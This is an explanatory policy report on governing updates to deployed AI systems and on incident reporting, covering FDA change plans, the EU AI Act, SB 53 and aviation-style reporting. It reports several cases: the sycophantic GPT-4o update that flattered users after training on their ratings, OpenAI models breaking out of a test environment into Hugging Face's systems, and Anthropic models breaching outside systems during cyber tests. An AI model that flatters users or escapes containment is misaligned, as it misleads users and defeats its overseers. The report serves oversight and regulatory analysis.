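Few manufacturers have used the scheme so far. In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 per cent) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*) found a higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent).

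The two counts are hard to reconcile because together they would leave only 15 plans for all of 2023 and 2025. The researchers probably used different lists of devices or counted plans differently. On either count, at least five in six devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some of the low uptake may be harmless, since a company that doesn't intend to change its software has no use for a plan. Other companies may not know what they will want to change. A manufacturer can describe next year's retraining fairly easily, but not how it will respond to a technique that doesn't exist yet.

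The researchers also checked what the plans contained. About 90 per cent listed the modifications, 83 per cent reported a protocol, 74 per cent a plan for notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so elements missing from the public record may still have been in the plans the FDA reviewed. Even so, a hospital could not rely on the public record to find out how its software might change.

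Among devices with a notification plan, 70 per cent used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33 per cent used a notice in the software and 30 per cent used direct correspondence. Just under half relied on a single method. If that method is a revised instruction manual, a radiologist could easily use a new version of the software for months without knowing it.

### An update made under a plan

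Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, or uses the first version's model if those details are missing.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers are at IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

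| Measure | Required minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of other patients whom it correctly rules out) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan also required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The new version passed easily. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1. This is good evidence against a large loss in sensitivity, but it doesn't establish that the new version is better.

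Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, because differences between patients could not explain a difference in the results. But the scans were collected between 2005 and 2018, and newer scanners may produce different images. A company that keeps testing on one set of patients may also choose versions that happen to suit those patients. The 10-point margin is also generous, because a new version could in principle be acceptable even with a true loss of 9 points, which would cut sensitivity from 41 to 32 per cent.

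### When another company updates the model

A change plan works best if the manufacturer controls the changes. Many newer products use a general-purpose model from another company, and that company may replace the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA said the paper was neither draft nor final guidance, and took comments until 19 October.

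According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. The agency asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the model's developer, and gave contracts and technical controls as examples. Formal policy may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and finalised its guidance on change plans only in December 2024.

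The FDA also suggested that a manufacturer could put a modified device through the same tests as the original. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) favours repeating a fixed test every night, so that the manufacturer would soon notice if a cloud company had replaced the model. Innolitics would gain from more such testing because it sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, but the idea is sensible and cheap. Its main weakness is that the test detects a change only after patients have begun receiving the new model's answers. If the model's developer agrees, a contract that keeps the manufacturer on a fixed version until it has tested the next one would prevent that.

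Some manufacturers may let a language model grade a device's answers and help choose which update to release. If the same model also approves the update, its blind spots affect both decisions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence such an update needs. The 2026 paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible or useful.

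### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with changes to high-risk systems mainly through three provisions, which will matter in practice once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

- **Article 3(23)** defines a substantial modification. It is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.
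- **Article 43(4)** requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer goes on using the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.
- **Article 15(4)** requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

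The amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 left all three unchanged. Suppose a company sells software that helps decide who receives a benefit. This is probably a high-risk use.

| | Compliance and purpose unaffected | Compliance affected or purpose changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned in the first assessment** | No new assessment. Example: retraining every three months that stays within the stated limits | No new assessment, but the provider must still keep the system compliant |
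| **Not planned** | No new assessment. Example: a faster way of loading files | Substantial modification, so a new assessment. Example: using the software to detect fraud |

The Act's requirements still apply to changes a provider has planned in advance. If a planned retraining made the benefit software inaccurate, the provider would have to correct it, although it would not need a new conformity assessment.

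The exception depends on how precisely the provider describes its planned changes. The Act calls for a "detailed description" without specifying how detailed. A plan such as "We will retrain the model to improve performance" could cover almost any change. A plan would be much easier for an authority to check if it named the source of the new data, the parts of the model that may change and the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group of claimants.

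The EU's written rules resemble the FDA's, but the check on providers is often weaker. The FDA reviews every change plan before it takes effect. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they would write the plan, judge whether it was detailed enough and later decide whether a change fell within it. An authority might look at those decisions only after something went wrong. Medical AI that needs an outside assessor under EU device law gets closer scrutiny.

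It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". Recital 128 of the Act describes this as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Software that engineers retrain every three months may therefore fall outside the special rule in Article 43(4). The provider could still rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes to any system.

### Feedback loops

The same doubt affects Article 15(4), although periodic retraining can create feedback loops too. Suppose the letter-sorting software finds 80 of every 100 urgent letters in language B and labels the other 20 routine. Caseworkers correct few of these errors, and the supplier trains the next version on the labels, so it learns to label such letters routine. If each retraining reduced the number found by 20%, the software would find 64 of every 100 after one retraining and about 51 after two.

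The software would seem to perform well throughout, because its outputs would match its own earlier labels. The supplier can break the loop by training and testing on letters that caseworkers have judged without seeing the software's label, such as those in the random sample the department already uses for its fairness check.

### Who decides that a modification is substantial?

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, propose a stricter test for medical systems: retraining would count as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance that the provider has recorded in the technical documentation. This would be easier to apply than asking whether "compliance" is affected. It could also catch improvements, since retraining a model to detect more tumours alters its recorded performance. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to include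 expected improvements in their plans.

Khan and Saeed apply the test to an imaginary chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. The developer of the underlying model retrains it, and the chatbot starts to rank patients differently although its provider has changed nothing. They recommend that the provider return to the last validated version, test the new one against the earlier baseline and on separate groups of patients, and coordinate a new assessment under the AI Act and device law. A clause in the deployer's contract would require that it be told of the change. This assumes that the old version is still available. The provider should settle that with the model's developer before signing a contract.

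Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A benefits office that rewrote the software's instructions to make it look for fraud as well could become responsible for technical documentation the office has never seen. The original provider must generally cooperate with the new provider.

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. In the memorandum to its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission listed them among the guidance it was preparing. Khan and Saeed still described the question as unsettled in September 2026. Until the guidelines are final, the safest course for a provider is to record why it considered each unplanned change minor and to keep test results from before and after the change.

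### How ten acceptable updates can add up to a bad one

A system can deteriorate even when a plan controls every update. Suppose the letter-sorting supplier may release any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate on a test set than the version it replaces. The original scores 95 per cent, and each update loses the full point.

| Version | Accuracy | Loss against previous version | Loss against original |
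|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 10 | 85% | 1 point | 10 points |

No update breaks the rule, but the software now makes three times as many mistakes. If the supplier also had to stay within 2 points of the original, it could release update 2 but not update 3.

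Losses are also easier to detect reliably when the department compares a new version with the original rather than only with the last version, because small losses can add up over several updates. By the formula used earlier for the fairness check, the department would need about 8,100 letters for each version to detect a fall from 95 to 94 per cent, but only about 140 to detect a fall from 95 to 85 per cent.

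Fibresolve's plan shows how much can depend on which earlier version an update is compared with. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe testing against "the originally authorized version" and, for groups of patients, also against "the prior version". These were the same when the second version was tested, but would differ for a third. The fixed minimums for sensitivity and specificity would limit the total decline, but sensitivity could still fall from 44.6 to just above 30 per cent.

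Reporting rules are unlikely to catch a slow decline either. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration because it isn't a reportable event. Each misread scan may look like an ordinary mistake, and no single update is obviously the cause.

### When the fixed baseline is out of date

A fixed test set is useful only while it resembles current work. It would no longer do so if, for example, a new benefit accounted for 30 per cent of the department's letters and the original test set contained no letters about that benefit.

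| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original types of letter | 95% | 92% |
| Accuracy on letters about the new benefit | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the current mix | 84.5% | 91.4% |

The new version breaks the 2-point limit, but it would correctly route about seven more letters in every hundred, so blocking it would make the service worse. The department should still find out which of the older letters account for the 3-point loss, because they might include the ones about children at risk.

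The department needs a new test set here, but replacing the old one could hide a decline in accuracy. If the supplier updates the model and the test set on the same day, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from better software or easier letters. The department can avoid this by running the old and new versions of the model on both test sets before it switches. It should also keep its fixed minimum accuracy and have someone other than the supplier approve the new baseline. Otherwise the supplier could make update 10's 85 per cent the new baseline, and accuracy could start falling a point at a time again.

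### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

An update can also fail in ways that none of the planned tests measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

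OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, and for this update it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

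| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off; none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A release test for sycophancy | None existed, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged such behaviour |

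OpenAI released an update that had good numbers despite a few testers' misgivings, and later called this "the wrong call". Part of the trouble was that the user trial was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then took users' approval as evidence that the model was good. A model that had learned to please people would probably pass that check.

Monitoring after release worked faster. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had that version and could run it. A hospital or department that depends on a supplier's model may have neither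 option.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if it can't measure them precisely and the user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

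The first of these changes is the most important, because the old process had no rule for a conflict between good scores and a tester's unease. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object or who can overrule them. The account is also the company's own, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers expressed their doubts.

### When does a changed general-purpose model count as new?

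The EU and California treat updates to general-purpose models differently from changes to a medical device or hiring system. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines distinguish between a model's developer and other companies.

A model that its developer keeps training is still the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes all later development by the same provider. The provider's duties continue throughout that lifecycle, but an update does not by itself create a new set of duties.

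Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the cutoff is 10²⁵ operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the Commission's general threshold for that type of model. A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes.

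California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a series of updates can bring a model over that threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

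SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It leaves that decision to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, who must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a report. Outsiders can compare the companies' criteria, but a company can choose a criterion that its own updates will rarely meet.

A trigger based on computing power is useful because a company can calculate the figure before training begins, and a small firm that adapts a model for its customers can be confident that it won't take on the duties of a leading laboratory. However, the amount of computing power used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

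- **Cheap training can matter a great deal.** Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests might take 10²¹ operations, about 0.003 per cent of the original training in the example above.
- **Some changes involve no training.** A developer can give a model access to a bank account, rewrite its instructions or let it work longer on each problem.
- **Small modifications can accumulate.** If four companies in turn each add a quarter of the original computation, the total doubles and none of them crosses the one-third line.

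The trigger can also catch changes that pose little new risk, such as expensive training in another language.

The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap for the most advanced models. Signatories must update their safety report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could weaken that case include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. This rule follows the model's abilities more closely than a fixed numerical threshold does, but it relies on the company to notice important changes.

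The GPT-4o update shows how difficult that can be. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would have counted as the same model regardless of how much it flattered people. A criterion based on the developer's expectations would probably have missed it too, because OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. A better criterion would compare the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of conversations, including some in which the user is wrong, upset or about to do something rash.

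## How do lessons from one system's failures reach others?

After an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI publicly described the test it had lacked. Any other developer could then add such a test before its own next release. This simple form of organisational learning depended on OpenAI choosing to publish and on other companies choosing to act. Laws, databases and international declarations are meant to make such exchanges more reliable, but most concentrate on getting failures reported, which is only an early part of learning from them.

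### Five steps from a failure to a changed requirement

Suppose one department's letter-sorting software labels letters about a new disability benefit as routine, although many are urgent. A second department uses a different product built on the same language model and will start to receive such letters in the spring. The second department can avoid the fault only if all of the following happen.

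| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Caseworkers who judge a random sample find urgent letters in the routine pile | Staff check only the letters that the software labelled urgent |
| Report | They tell the head of service and the supplier, giving dates and the software version | They move the letters by hand and tell nobody |
| Analysis of causes | The supplier finds that the software relies on the word "urgent", which these claimants rarely use | The investigation ends at "the software made an error" |
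| Sharing | The first department sends others a description of the fault and a way to test for it | The supplier's contract treats faults as confidential |
| Revision | The second department adds such letters to its acceptance test and its contract | The warning goes to a mailbox that no buyer or engineer reads |

One weak step can stop a lesson from getting through, even if the others work well. If each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the lesson gets through in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of cases. Perfect reporting would raise that to only 41 per cent.

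The analysis of causes largely determines who can use a lesson. A finding that "version 4.2 misroutes letters about the new benefit" helps only customers who have that version. If the analysis also shows that the software recognises urgency mainly from the word "urgent", any department can test for the same problem, whatever product it has bought.

### Serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act

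Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in practice from December 2027 at the earliest. A serious incident, in the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
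- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The deadlines are more precise.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
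| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and add to it later.

Most reports will go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. In July 2026 the European Union changed the recipient for some providers. For example, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the Commission's AI Office. The office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based.

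According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the purpose of Article 73 is to reveal risks sooner, hold those responsible to account, speed up the response to problems and give the public more confidence in AI. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and large-scale. If the final guidance keeps that limit, discrimination by a hiring tool used on a few dozen applicants might never be reported, even if larger employers are about to buy the tool. The final version was still unpublished in the summer of 2026, although Latham & Watkins had expected it to apply from 2 August.

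Article 73 would probably not cover the fault in the letter-sorting example either. The software may not be high-risk, and a few weeks of delayed letters may not be serious harm. If a caseworker found a letter about a child at risk just in time, there would be no harm to report.

### Why a report to an authority is not enough

An authority that receives a report has to decide whether the system is still dangerous and whether the provider broke the law. It can restrict or recall the system, which protects other users of the same product. The second department uses a different product, so it benefits only if someone turns the report into a general warning, which Article 73 doesn't require. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission will be able to compare cases from across the EU, but the article doesn't require it to publish its findings.

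Early reports also tend to come before anyone knows the cause. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But if the investigation takes six months, others will learn from it only if someone is still following the case. A company that may be fined also has a reason to leave out suspicions it can't yet prove.

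California's SB 53 does slightly more to help others learn from failures. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year from 2027. Aggregation protects companies, but it may remove the technical detail that other developers would need to learn from the incidents.

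A company's report of an incident can leave questions open, as a case from July 2026 shows. During an in-house test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to contain them and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena use the case to argue for stronger duties to share information.

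Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. They consider this incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. Article 55 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Four months after the incident, the Commission was still gathering basic facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The answers about changed practices could help other developers if the Commission shared them. The AI Office included incidents in a briefing to the Act's Advisory Forum that month, so some information does circulate among officials and advisers.

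Other developers have had similar failures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. These disclosures suggest that a mistake in one company's test set-up is worth checking for in another's, though nobody can tell from them whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of the incidents.

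### The OECD's reporting framework and public databases

Reports are easier to compare if they record the same things. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected, the model and its task. The Commission wants its approach to be consistent with this framework. The framework is voluntary, and reports that follow it can still have gaps. For example, an organisation that doesn't know which version of a model it was using will have to leave that part of the form empty.

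The OECD also distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. The letter that a caseworker rescued in time would count as a hazard. Organisations can often learn as much from hazards as from incidents, and they may discuss hazards more freely because nobody was hurt.

Public databases rely on published accounts instead of reports to an authority. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases automatically from the news. A procurement team could look up past failures of hiring software and turn them into questions for suppliers. The databases contain less information about causes, because journalists rarely see a system's training data, version history or alarm limits. They also over-represent dramatic failures, because a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to make the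 news than software that delays one letter in fifty.

### What 480 public incidents reveal about monitoring

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to look for signs that organisations had monitored their systems. From 1,365 records they selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated content analysis to compare the reports and metadata with provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the NIST framework.

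| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 | 77.1% of incidents |
| No evidence of a report under Article 73 | 82.9% of the incidents to which the researchers applied it |
| Some form of recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% of incidents |
| Detected by internal monitoring | 24 incidents (5%) |
| Compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, if detected internally | 87.5% (21 of 24) |
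| Compliant or partly compliant with Article 72, if detected by others | 5.3% (24 of 456) |

Much of the gap between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent comes from the way the researchers measured compliance, so it is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks. Their indicator for Article 72 combined monitoring keywords with the method of detection, so an incident that internal monitoring had found could score well partly for that reason. Their significance test (p < 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't remove this circularity.

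Mumtaz and colleagues also point to a similar pattern under NIST's framework, which they treat as independent, but the two measures seem to overlap. The last two rows contain 21 and 24 incidents, which together make up 9.4 per cent of the total. The study found continuous monitoring under NIST in the same share of incidents.

The keyword method can find only what someone wrote. A company might check its system every day without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues have a separate category for insufficient evidence, but they still label the 77.1 per cent "non-compliant". They have not yet compared their automatic coding with expert judgements.

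The study can show that published accounts rarely mention such monitoring, but not that providers broke Article 72. That article covers only providers of high-risk systems within the Act's reach, and its duties had no practical effect during the years studied. Many of the incidents would have been outside its scope anyway. By the researchers' count, the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents.

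The study's figure for data protection impact assessments also seems to include cases that the law didn't cover. The study reports no evidence of an assessment for 99.6 per cent of incidents. The remaining 0.4 per cent would be less than one incident out of 219, so the calculation must have used a larger total. Organisations also often keep these assessments private.

The labels for NIST's Manage functions don't match NIST's own text either.

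| Function | Label in the study | NIST's text, in summary | Where NIST covers the labelled activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage 1 | Monitoring | Prioritise, respond to and manage the risks already identified | Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1 |
| Manage 2 | Risk response | Plan and carry out strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm | Partly here, partly in Manage 1 |
| Manage 3 | Communication | Manage risks and benefits from third parties | Mainly Manage 4.3 |
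| Manage 4 | Decommissioning | Document and regularly monitor risk treatments, including response, recovery and communication plans | Govern 1.7, Manage 2.4 and part of Manage 4.1 |

NIST's framework appears to do fairly well in the study largely because so many organisations withdrew their systems, and the researchers counted withdrawals under Manage 4. But NIST's Manage 4 mostly covers monitoring and communication, and the researchers found evidence of each in fewer than one incident in ten.

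The finding that outsiders detected 95 per cent of the incidents depends less on keywords, but heavily on which failures reach the database. Suppose organisations found 9,000 of 10,000 failures themselves and 24 of those became public, while outsiders found the other 1,000 and publicised 456. The database would show internal detection in 5 per cent of cases, although the true share was 90 per cent. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that failures resolved internally are probably under-represented. They also accept that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, so the monitoring may not explain the difference.

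### The alerts promised in the Paris Call

An alert can reach people who don't know they are at risk and so wouldn't think to search a database. In October 2026, after talks in Paris, French president Emmanuel Macron named faster sharing of serious-incident alerts as one of three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November and includes a promise to share such alerts.

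Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four non-governmental organisations. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the companies on either side of the July incident, both signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

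The promise is far from a testable requirement. It sets no deadline, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. To make the promise work, the signatories would have to agree on what triggers an alert, who receives it and what the recipients must then check. They would also need a rule for alerts that describe unfixed weaknesses. These could help attackers, so other developers might need to receive them before the public does.

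### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation's best-known reporting scheme grew out of a lesson that one airline did not share with others. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

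The US Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts remove identifying details, alert whoever can fix a hazard and publish lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

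AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work.

| Condition in aviation | Position in AI |
|---|---|
| A neutral body receives the reports | Article 73 reports go to authorities that can take action against the provider |
| People who report have some protection from penalties | A report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't rule out a penalty |
| Individuals report near misses | The EU duties fall on companies and mainly concern harm that has already happened |
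| Crews share airports, aircraft types and a technical vocabulary | The same model can behave differently with each customer's data and instructions |
| Independent investigators can obtain evidence and publish the causes of accidents | AI has no established equivalent |

The point about Article 55 comes from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It removes one reason not to report incidents, but a company could still worry that an honest report will start an investigation.

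A supplier can often correct every customer's copy of an AI model within days, whereas refitting a fleet of aircraft can take years. This speed helps only if the supplier knows about the fault and other suppliers hear of it too.

Confidential reporting also has drawbacks. People harmed by a system may need to know which company was responsible, and removing names makes this harder to find out. Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because publicised problems attract more reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for AI reporting systems have different and sometimes conflicting goals. Aviation deals with this by running confidential reporting alongside mandatory accident reports and investigations, and AI regulators could do the same.

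### A learning function for the UK government

Chakraborty proposes a shared learning function for UK government departments. He suggests that the Responsible AI Unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could host it, if its remit and resources allow. After an incident, a department would review the causes and compare them with what it had assumed before launch. The unit would regularly publish anonymised lessons, and a working group from several departments would revise the guidance.

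The proposal also covers purchasing, so contracts can include lessons from earlier failures. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates contracts for public bodies, could require suppliers to keep records of model versions, give departments access to raw logs and report monitoring results in a standard format. In the letter-sorting example, the second department might then receive the improved test as part of a standard contract, even if none of its staff had read the warning.

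Lessons may be hard to anonymise in government. If only one department handles disability benefits, a lesson about disability benefit letters identifies that department. The lesson would have to describe the fault in general terms, and reviewers would need to check that it was still specific enough to test. The function would also need staff, and Chakraborty acknowledges that neither the unit nor the Crown Commercial Service's work in this area is yet operating at full scale.

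He outlines a study of three to five departments to test the proposal. Researchers would collect data for 6 to 12 months before the change and at least 18 months after it, and where possible compare the results with those of departments that had not adopted the model. He suggests five outcome measures, each of which would need to be used carefully.

| Measure | What it records | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
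| Time to detection | Time from the start of a problem to the first internal warning | Dating the start requires a baseline, which comparison departments may lack |
| Time to escalation | Time from detection until the responsible senior official knows or the department declares an incident | Staff could improve the figure by escalating trivial problems |
| Repeated incidents | How often a known type of incident recurs, in the same department or another | Better detection could make the number rise |
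| Quality of documents | Completeness, traceability and usefulness, scored against agreed criteria | Good documents may not change anyone's decisions |
| Procurement changes | Changes to contracts or specifications that result from evidence gathered in operation | A changed contract may not prevent the next failure |

Chakraborty thinks changes in procurement are the most direct test of whether lessons return to earlier decisions. Repeated incidents are a better measure of whether those lessons help, but a small study might not have enough of them. If the departments would normally average six repeated incidents in 18 months, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so only a count of zero or one would meet the usual 5 per cent standard. Even if the new function halved the true rate, the study would have only about a 20 per cent chance of seeing a count that low.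 Including near misses would give the researchers more cases, provided that departments recorded them in the same way before and after the change.
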